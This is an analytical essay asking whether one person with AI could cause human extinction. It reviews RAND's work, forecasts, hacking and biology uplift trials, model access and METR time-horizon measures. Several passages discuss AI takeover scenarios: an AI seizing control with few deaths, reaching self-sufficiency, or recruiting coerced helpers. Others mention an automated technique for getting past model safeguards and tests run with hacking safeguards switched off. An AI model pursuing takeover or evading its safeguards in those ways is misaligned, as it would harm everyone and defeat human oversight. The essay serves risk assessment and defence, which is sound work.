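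Survivors are harder to wipe out if they are scattered in many separate groups, even when each group is very likely to die. Suppose, as an invented example, that the survivors of a first attack live in 1,000 groups, and that each independently has a 1 per cent chance of surviving whatever comes next. The chance that every group dies is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. To have an even chance of killing everyone, an attacker would need about a 99.93 per cent chance of killing each group. With only 100 groups, a 99 per cent chance of killing each would give the attacker more than a one-in-three chance of killing everyone.

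The calculation depends heavily on each group's survival being independent of the others'. If one cause affects every group in the same way, having a thousand groups makes it hardly more likely that anyone survives than having one. No group can move away from a change in the whole planet's climate, which is probably why RAND had more trouble with deliberate heating than with weapons.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that anyone who predicts extinction must identify a mechanism that would eliminate all the survivors, in addition to the process that devastates the world's institutions. Evidence that a process could cause that devastation is not evidence that such a mechanism exists. Most arguments that one person could act quickly, including Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis and Amodei's malicious loner, are about the devastation rather than the elimination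 of all the survivors.

ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a combination of disasters is the most plausible route to extinction, and the RAND team wrote that a capable attacker might realistically use more than one method. This weakens any argument that rules out the known threats one at a time. But each method would be a separate project, with its own equipment and chances of failure or discovery, so a state or a large organisation is much better placed to combine them than one person.

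A second disaster could also come from nature. RAND's team warned that a small surviving population might die out because it was more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. That could take centuries. One study that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites uses how long the human genus has survived to estimate that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 870,000 per year. If the survivors faced a yearly risk a thousand times that upper limit and never recovered, they would still last 870 years on average.

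### What the attacker's machines run on

Vermeer's fourth requirement, carrying on without humans, most clearly separates extinction from devastation. RAND's team thought somebody would have to take further action after society began to collapse, and that once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, records a similar argument from one sceptic. The sceptic thinks that AI can't sustain itself without human infrastructure and that superintelligence will probably arrive before that changes, so if civilization collapsed, the AI would die out but some people would survive.

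In Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss how long AI will need people. Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI that controls enough mines, factories, power plants and robots to keep growing its own population if every human died. She thinks it is more likely than not to exist within 10 years. Lee thinks there is less than a 10 per cent chance that it will exist within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

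Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. Lee gives reasons to think the number will fall slowly. The jobs are spread around the world, so even if a machine can do 99 per cent of the work at a Chilean mine, someone still has to be there to do the rest. Much of the knowledge also isn't written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and she thinks a sufficiently general AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

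An attacker's machines would probably fail long before almost everyone was dead, even though the tens of millions of workers they needed are well under 1 per cent of humanity. Unless the attacker could spare those workers, power-station engineers and miners would die at about the same rate as everybody else. By the time half of humanity had died, so would about half of the workers the machines needed, and many of the surviving workers would have stopped going to work.

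Cotra considers self-sufficiency a requirement for AI systems to carry out full extinction themselves. Her definition is too demanding for the case of a person who wants everyone dead, including themselves. That person would not need an economy afterwards, so their machines would not have to multiply, mine anything or make new chips. The machines would only have to keep working until the last survivor died, though the attacker may need an economy until then. Closing a chip factory would not stop the chips already in use, but a power cut would.

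How long that is depends on the method. If the harm continued by itself once begun, the attacker would need nothing more, and the collapse of human labour would make no difference. If somebody had to go after isolated groups one by one, the machines would need power, repairs and transport across every inhabited region for months or years after people had stopped providing them. Lee's and Cotra's dates therefore matter a great deal for the second method but hardly at all for the first.

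An intermediate possibility is that a small human workforce keeps the AI going. Cotra asks Lee about a thousand unskilled people with cameras and earpieces, doing whatever the AI tells them. Lee thinks something like this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though it would take far more than a thousand people. He hopes nobody would put up with it. Cotra thinks that once the number needed falls to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing defectors could be enough for AI systems to take over. An owner who wants to kill everyone would find it harder to recruit helpers than a power-seeking AI would, because the AI can offer them a future. The owner would have to lie about the purpose or find people who shared it.

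Some people also argue that AI would leave humanity alone because it depends on people. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) discusses a version by Blake Richards and co-authors, who argue that a superintelligence would want to preserve humans because they are "as fundamental to AI's existence as oxygen-producing plants are to ours". This may be some reassurance about an AI that values its own survival, but not about a person who doesn't value theirs, or an AI that simply obeys that person.

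### What forecasters think

Nobody can calculate the probability of human extinction from past cases, so researchers have asked people to estimate it. The best-known attempt is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes its two groups as experts on the various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. The organisers counted any fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction, so even these figures include outcomes with survivors.

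Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions have now been resolved, and the superforecasters did badly on those about AI. They gave a 2.3 per cent chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025, while the experts gave 8.6 per cent. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 resolved questions, and that a person's accuracy did not correlate with their view of the risk of extinction. The superforecasters' mistakes are a reason to expect capable AI sooner than they did. The mistakes are much less informative about whether anyone could reach the last survivors, because a forecaster can badly misjudge AI's progress in mathematics and still be right about that.

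Other well-known estimates cover more than extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Someone who expected AI to rule over billions of living people could have given a high answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project that brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI. Under the project's definition, very low well-being could count as an existential catastrophe, as could extinction.

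The Forecasting Research Institute has newer forecasts for something less than extinction, a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10 per cent of the world's people die within five years. It surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public between 19 May and 10 June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10 per cent if it is rapid, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert's figures for a catastrophe by 2030 were 0.08 per cent and 1 per cent respectively.

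Any extinction that took less than five years would also be a catastrophe of this size, so a consistent forecaster must give it a probability no higher than that of the catastrophe. The share that involves a malicious individual must be lower still. When the institute asked about much smaller disasters, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, forecasters most often expected them to come from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, then from military systems. They placed deliberate human weaponization of AI in a lower tier, along with transport accidents. None of these surveys covered one person killing everyone, so quoting any of their figures as the probability of that would be a mistake.

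Individual researchers differ even more widely than the groups do. On engineered biological threats, ÓhÉigeartaigh cites two researchers who think full extinction extremely unlikely and the philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimate for the coming century is 1 in 30. Some critics think the whole exercise is misguided. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, of the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, told the Los Angeles Times that AI doomsday arguments "just don’t really hold water" and that they help the leading companies recruit. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of high estimates of existential risk, has argued that talk of such risks lets AI companies present themselves as safety-minded and distracts from the harm their products already do. Swoboda and colleagues looked for evidence of this distraction and found little. In any case, companies' motives for discussing extinction don't affect how hard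 it would be to cause.

### Replies to the sceptics

The Existential Risk Observatory responded to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objects that Vermeer's team studied three known threats without explaining why a future AI would use only those. The group also considers it a poor method to try to predict what something vastly smarter than humans would do.

This reply can apply to one person as well as to an autonomous AI, if the person's AI can do original science and the defenders' AI has not already found the same method and prepared for it. The possibility of an unknown weapon supports the reply less than it seems to, because a new method would still have to overcome the obstacles RAND identified, which were mostly that people are spread out and machines need upkeep. Self-replicating technology might overcome both. Cotra thinks it hard to rule out that superintelligent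 systems could invent tiny self-replicating machines, which would make humanoid robots unnecessary, while Lee suspects this might take decades. One reader of the Observatory's post reasonably asked for at least one counterexample strategy, but anyone who had a convincing one ought not to publish it, so this part of the argument is unlikely to be settled in public.

In a related reply about dependence on humans, Swoboda and colleagues say they think a superintelligence would probably find ways to get resources without human assistance, such as making money on financial markets and manipulating people through persuasive content. A lone owner could benefit from both. But money and persuasion are ways of getting other people to do things. They work while there are markets to trade on and workers to hire, and they stop working at about the point where RAND's difficulty begins.

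The Observatory mainly argues that RAND studied the wrong task. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in a territory. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. An AI, or a team led by one, could likewise take control with relatively few deaths and then cause extinction by any means, over any length of time.

This objection is serious for an autonomous AI, which could rule the world and build its own robots and power supply before it stopped relying on people. It is much weaker for one person in a hurry. The Dutch surrendered to a state whose army was already in their country, and they expected most of their people to live. People have little reason to surrender to someone they know wants everyone dead, so the person would have to hide that aim from billions of subjects while relying on their work. A commenter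 defending the post writes that an AI would have billions of years to carry out its plan, but a human ruler would have only a few decades, and even that is far longer than the year the puzzle gives the attacker.

The last reply is that a slow extinction is still extinction, whether a person or an AI causes it. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between avoiding extinction for a stated period and avoiding it altogether. They also distinguish between the point when a population can no longer reproduce and the death of its last member. An attack that left people alive but unable to have children could therefore end the species a lifetime later, without robots, supplies or further action from the attacker, who might have died on the first day. The sceptics' points about upkeep do not apply to such an attack. But to call it extinction in advance, one would have to show that none of the survivors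 could find a remedy in the decades they had left.

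## What AI now gives to lone attackers and to defenders

Amodei expects AI to give an average person a specialist's abilities, while RAND's team found obstacles to extinction that better advice may not remove. Researchers have begun to test part of this disagreement by measuring uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with AI than with other available help, such as a search engine. Much of the evidence comes from computer hacking and biology, and the results differ greatly between the two.

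### Breaking into a simulated company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated computer network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, this one had no deliberately planted way in, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that both OpenAI models took over the target part of the network in every run they completed, with no human help. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

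GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, excluding a twelfth run lost to an unrelated fault, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore cost about $11 an hour while it devised new attack techniques. That is less than the lowest guess in the 2023 dialogue for an early human-level AI, so the price alone would not stop many people.

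Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass the test. The first model to complete an easier AISI simulation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, did so only in April, and it succeeded in just 3 of 10 attempts.

Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network ran automated protection software, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or trying to remove them. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. The test therefore measures what the models can do once they are partly inside a network, but does not show whether they could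 have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting points in the next version.

Other conditions probably held the models back. Nobody steered them, and AISI thinks human guidance or a bigger budget could improve the results. *GPT-6.2 Astra от OpenAI решила самую сложную киберзадачу за пять часов*, from the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, reports that the NCSC suspects Zero Energy was better protected than many real company networks. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided.

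Results are more mixed in tests on real software and hardware. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14 to 17 per cent at each of these levels. Neither model solved any at the top level, which Irregular calls "elite".

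OpenAI, which has its own scale, rates a model "Critical" for hacking if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the model.

AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. But in this test a human only had to set the goal, so someone who knew nothing about hacking would have done as well as an expert who didn't intervene. Sandberg found that the most lethal weapons of the past needed large support teams. An AI can now do much of such a team's work when all of that work takes place on computers.

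### Attacks on real organisations

A week before AISI published its results, the NCSC said that real attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers mostly run freely available hacking software on cheap open models, or on commercial models reached through illegal resellers. These agents work faster than human attackers, search exhaustively and cost little to run in large numbers.

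The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses that attackers were exploiting, and it thinks standard security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The agents are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that future ones may be stealthier. The attacks of autumn 2026 are old attacks made much cheaper, unlike Zero Energy, where the models had to invent their own techniques.

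The lower price matters because most organisations have old weaknesses. In the year to August 2026 the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, 80 of them nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The agency expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure over the next two years, probably by hostile states. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) adds that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want. If so, AI will mostly bring more of the theft, extortion and espionage that most attackers already want.

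These attacks have done harm. One AI-powered hack shut down some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days. But such disruption is very far from mass death, which nobody in these accounts was trying to cause.

### Novices with AI in a biology laboratory

Biology researchers have compared people who have AI with people who don't, which AISI did not do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public randomised trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had little laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best AI models of summer 2025, with safety filters off. They worked alone on a demanding series of laboratory procedures, in four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their only training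 was in safety and how to use AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core series, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any other resource, including any single AI model. Over the weeks, the people with AI came to think it helped them less, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

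This is a fairly direct test of Amodei's worry that AI could guide an average person through a complicated project for weeks or months, and the AI models of 2025 did not do it. However, so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of finishing to a quarter of what it would be without AI to multiplying it by 2.6. People with AI tended to get further through the intermediate steps. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

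The uplift was much larger on computer-based work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 biology novices, 47 of whom had a background in science or engineering and could program. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two studies and reports that these novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as those with only the internet. Both studies used AI models from about the same period, so newer AI does not explain the gap. Most of it probably comes from the difference between answering a question on a screen and getting a physical procedure to work, though the studies also measured success differently.

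Earlier trials were mostly smaller, and several did not show that AI helped. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 comparison of 15 teams and an Anthropic trial with 30 experts, neither of which found significant uplift, and an Anthropic laboratory study with eight people, which found no evidence of uplift. A 2025 controlled trial of two Anthropic models reported that people did 2.53 times as well with Opus 4, the stronger model, and 1.70 times as well with Sonnet 4.

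Researchers disagree about why the laboratory trial found so little. One explanation is tacit knowledge, which people gain only through hands-on practice. In a post published by METR (2026), a co-author of the trial recalls that an OpenAI model had already outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. If an AI that good at answering questions still could not help novices finish, perhaps they lacked practical skill rather than information.

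The other explanation is that the AI gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was often wrong and that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. This makes the trial less reassuring, because better models can correct bad advice, though they can't easily supply hands-on skill. Somebody would have to repeat the trial to find out whether the novices would have finished with a newer model.

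Real cases add little to the evidence from trials. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence that an AI agent had ever independently started a biological weapons project, but that finding concerns AI acting alone. The trials are much better evidence about what AI would do for a person.

### Why success in one field does not carry over

None of these tests measured a route to extinction. Zero Energy ended when a model controlled part of a fictional company's network, and the biology trial ended when a novice completed some procedures or ran out of time. If an AI always succeeds at the first and rarely helps with the second, averaging the two results would not measure its power to kill.

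A plan that depends on several steps can't be more likely to succeed than its hardest step. Suppose a plan has a computing step with a 50 per cent chance of success and a physical step with a 5 per cent chance, which gives the whole plan a 2.5 per cent chance. A perfect hacking AI would raise the computing step to 100 per cent and the whole plan to 5 per cent, which is the most that progress in hacking alone could achieve.

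Even within biology, harm does not rise in proportion to uplift. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters would consider a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if a repeat of the laboratory trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. If laboratory skill were the only obstacle, five times as many capable people would cut the expected wait for a disaster to a fifth. The forecasters' answer implies that the wait would only halve, presumably because attackers face other obstacles and some outbreaks start with accidents. These estimates are also for an outbreak, which is still very far from human extinction.

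Hacking is relevant to one of RAND's four conditions for extinction, which is control of the physical systems that create the threat. A company's research network is not one of those systems. An attacker who managed to shut down essential services on a large scale might also cut the power to their own AI.

### Who can use the strongest models

A lone attacker may not be able to get the models that did best in these tests. AI companies now keep some models to themselves, offer others to selected customers, and release others to the public with safeguards. But anyone can download open-weight models and run them on their own computers, and the makers can't withdraw them afterwards or see how people use them.

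*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the stronger models can be safely released. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Withholding a model greatly reduces the number of people who could use it to attack, leaving only employees and anyone who steals it. A murderous individual among them could come fairly close to having an AI that nobody else has.

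Anthropic decided in April 2026 to limit Claude Mythos Preview to selected customers instead of releasing it to the public, after announcing that the model had found thousands of unknown software flaws, some of them decades old. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* explains that Anthropic let technology suppliers use the model to find and fix such flaws under Project Glasswing. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public, but with stricter limits than the version AISI tested, and users must pass a separate check to get its hacking-related functions.

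Safeguards on public models stop some attackers, but people find ways round them. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique that gets past the protections on even the best-defended models. The illegal resellers the NCSC describes also provide access to commercial models for people who could not, or would not, buy it under their own names. An attacker who gets past a public model's safeguards has the same AI as most defenders.

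Attackers need no such tricks with open-weight models, but these models are weaker. AISI found in 2026 that two leading Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The open models were also cheaper in one of AISI's simulations, where, according to The Decoder, a long run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

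OpenAI released the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If open models keep trailing closed ones by four to seven months, a model with similar hacking ability will become available for anyone to download sometime between about March and June 2027. Haigh also expects this during 2027. The date could easily be later. AISI cautioned that its measurements do not predict whether open models will reproduce the biggest recent jumps in ability. In July, it found that Kimi K3, another open-weight model, trailed the leading American closed models.

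Filtering out dangerous material before training might make open models safer in biology. AISI tested this on models that work with proteins and found that it removed the intended knowledge without doing much other damage, but that a determined user might be able to undo the effect with further training. That training would require some expertise, unless an AI supplied it.

An attacker who relies on open models is therefore about six months behind the best-equipped defenders, a lead of the size that Kokotajlo feared a rival could not overcome. But those defenders are AI companies, a few large technology suppliers and some government agencies. A small hospital can't use their most advanced models, so it benefits only through software that somebody else has made safer.

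### What defenders have done with AI

AI has so far helped defenders most by making software safer for everyone. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Such a proof covers every input that meets the stated conditions, not just the inputs somebody tested, and another program can check that the reasoning is correct. In some of the libraries, Claude first had to fix bugs that made the properties false.

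Such proofs used to take too much work for nearly all software. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying a single operating-system kernel, seL4. A more intelligent AI gives an attacker little advantage when a correct proof rules out the flaw the attacker is looking for, so these proofs are one of the few defences that an AI arms race does not weaken.

But each proof covers only the property it states. One of Anthropic's examples shows that certain test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error, on inputs up to a set size. That doesn't protect against an employee who hands over a password. In the NCSC's figures, 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, including deceptive messages and the misuse of genuine accounts. Organisations also have to install the improved software. Haigh wants them to repair known flaws within hours rather than days,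 and to take offline any internet-facing system that nobody can repair.

David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because nobody can yet rely on AI that defends a network by itself. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* adds that defenders can't use AI the same way attackers can. One likely reason is that an attacker whose AI breaks something on a stranger's network can move on, but a defender who lets an AI change a working hospital's systems could do as much damage as an intruder.

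This advantage could be temporary. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how the government has begun trying out frontier models in its own defences. Suppliers can also use AI to remove flaws before criminals get a model good enough to find them. When defenders remove a flaw, they can keep it out of later versions, so an attacker has to find another. How long the advantage lasts probably depends more on how quickly ordinary organisations replace old systems than on which side has the better model.

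In biology, defenders can rely partly on measures that work whichever AI an attacker has. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* lists a report in Science on new US rules for certain laboratory orders, intended to deter bioterrorism. RAND has warned that no single safeguard can prevent someone from trying to develop weapons with AI. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, RAND recommends several layers of safeguards, including limits on access, checks on purchases, detection of misuse, and deterrence.

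Britain is also paying for AI that would help after an outbreak begins. Its new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the official statement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. The two companies will give the lab access to their strongest relevant models. The lab's first projects are meant to detect new biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments.

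An AI might design a vaccine very quickly, but people would still have to test it and, as Sotos pointed out, produce and distribute it. When the remedy needs factories and the attack does not, the slow build-out that Davidson expected to protect defenders puts them at a disadvantage.

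## Working time and calendar time

Designing a vaccine is mostly thought, so it is best measured in working time (hours of skilled labour). Getting the vaccine to a billion people mostly involves other kinds of work and is best measured in calendar time. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, and a calendar year has 8,760 hours. An AI that ran day and night at human speed would do about 4.4 work-years of labour in one calendar year. At five times human speed it would do about 22, and a hundred copies at that speed would do about 2,200, provided there was useful work for all of them. Scott Alexander's phrase about a "subjective century" in one year is based on this kind of calculation.

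The time an AI spends running differs from both working time and calendar time. Suppose a program would take a skilled engineer 20 hours to write, and an AI writes it in 4. If the only person who can approve it is away for two weeks, the working time is 20 hours, the running time is 4 hours and the calendar time is two weeks.

AI companies often measure their AIs' work in running time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from September, reports 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour in the company's research organisation. An agent-workday is eight hours of an AI running. By October the figure was 5.7 per researcher, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Some of the runs failed, and an hour of running can produce much more or much less than an hour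 of human work, so this figure does not mean that the AI did the work of 5.7 researchers.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR's time horizon measures working time. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They paid skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and timed them. They then ran AI systems on the same tasks and fitted a curve showing how the chance of success falls as the human time rises. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model they tested, had a horizon of 59 minutes.

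By November 2026 the best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. Growing from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours took nearly five doublings, or one every 4.2 months, so progress has probably sped up. The comparison is loose because METR changed the tasks, as its older set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

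METR's first projection already looks slow. Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reports that METR expected AI to reach a horizon of one work-month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months from 27 hours, it would reach 167 hours in about nine and a half months, around September 2027.

A 27-hour horizon means that an AI succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person 27 hours, not that it can run unattended for that long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 27-hour task might take an AI five or six hours. METR wants tasks whose parts depend on one another, such as debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes another fault. A thousand one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because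 a thousand copies of the AI could solve them separately.

The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, and its main figures cover software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The people it times are skilled, but they start each task without prior context, as a new employee would.

Real work is also messier than a test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses figures from inside AI companies to estimate that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Projections from METR's tests gave task lengths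 41 and 33 times as long.

Part of the gap comes from whose working time is measured. An expert who knows the project can be up to ten times as fast as the skilled newcomers METR uses, so the same work looks much shorter when an AI company measures it. A lone person working outside their own field is closer to METR's newcomers, or slower still, so METR's estimate is probably fairer for them. But their project would be at least as messy as anything at Google, and the rest of Naam's gap would still apply to it.

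Richard Ngo's t-AGI is a more demanding standard than METR's measure, because the AI has to beat most experts at most mental work they do in time t. Ngo says a one-month AGI would have to be better than experts at work like founding a company, writing very large programs and making new scientific discoveries. He expects a one-year AGI to beat individual people at nearly everything, since most projects break down into parts that take less than a year. An AI with a 27-hour horizon is not a 27-hour AGI, because it only has to succeed half the time, in a few technical fields.

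Ngo also extends the scale to groups, so an AI can be rated against some number of experts working together for time t. This version may be more useful for analyzing a lone attacker, who would want an AI to do the work of a team.

### Why long projects fail

If an AI can finish a 27-hour task half the time, it might seem that it could finish a month's work by doing six such tasks in a row. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, shows why that goes badly. He proposed that an AI has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, measured in human minutes. Success then decays with task length as a radioactive substance decays with time, and the horizon is the half-life:

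chance of success = 2^(−task length / horizon)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An AI with a 50 per cent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 per cent chance of completing two days' work. An AI with a 27-hour horizon completes a 167-hour work-month, which is 6.2 half-lives long, about 1.4 per cent of the time.

If the model is right, the reason is that a long task is a series of smaller ones, any of which can make the whole task fail, and that the AI is poor at recovering from its mistakes. The model fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. People did better than the model predicts. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and on more than a fifth of the 12-hour tasks, where a constant failure rate would give less than 1 per cent.

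Ord changed his mind about AI in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who added a second number, k, to the model:

chance of success = 2^(−(task length / horizon)^k)

When k is 1, this is the original model. When k is below 1, the AI becomes less likely to fail the further it gets. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI he examined, usually about 0.6. For people it was about 0.37.

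OpenAI's figures from later in the year also show that assuming a constant failure rate is too pessimistic about long tasks. A November follow-up to the company's September post, *Research acceleration*, estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. The second group is about twice as long, so a constant failure rate would imply a success rate of 46 per cent squared, or 21 per cent. In March the rates were 23 and 13 per cent, and a constant failure rate would have implied only 5 per cent for the longer tasks.

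The table gives the chance of success for an AI with a 27-hour horizon. The last column uses the kind of curve METR fits to its data, with the slope that matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Length of task | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) | METR's kind of curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours (a workday) | 81% | 72% | 77% |
| 27 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 167 hours (a work-month) | 1.4% | 13% | 14% |
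| 2,000 hours (a work-year) | practically zero | 0.01% | 1.3% |

For a month's work, the two models that fit the newer data nearly agree, giving about nine or ten times the original answer. For a year's work, they differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Ord notes that the data do not show which is right at the extremes, and he only slightly prefers the model with k. METR (2026) also examined the effect of its own modelling choices and found that capping tasks at eight hours lowers its 50 per cent horizon by 10 to 15 per cent, which is small compared with the two models' disagreement about a year's work.

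High reliability is a separate difficulty. Under the constant model, an AI with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 24 minutes. With k at 0.6, that falls to less than two minutes. These shorter task lengths would matter more than the 27-hour horizon to someone whose plan includes steps they can try only once.

The falling failure rate has two possible causes. The AI may get better as it goes, because it learns the problem and corrects its early errors. Or the tasks may differ in difficulty, so that the AI fails the hard ones early and the tasks that remain are mostly easy. In the second case, a particular project might be too hard for the AI from the start, and the 13 per cent in the table would describe a mixture of projects rather than the odds for any one of them.

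### Checking and retrying

All these figures are for a single attempt with nobody checking the work. Suppose the 167-hour project divides into 21 stages of about eight hours each, and the constant model holds, so the AI gets each stage right 81 per cent of the time. If something checks each stage perfectly, and the AI repeats any stage it gets wrong, it will need 1.23 attempts per stage on average. The project then takes about 206 hours of work instead of 167 and nearly always succeeds. Without the checks, the AI would need 73 attempts at the whole project on average to succeed once, and it would still need a way to recognise the attempt that worked.

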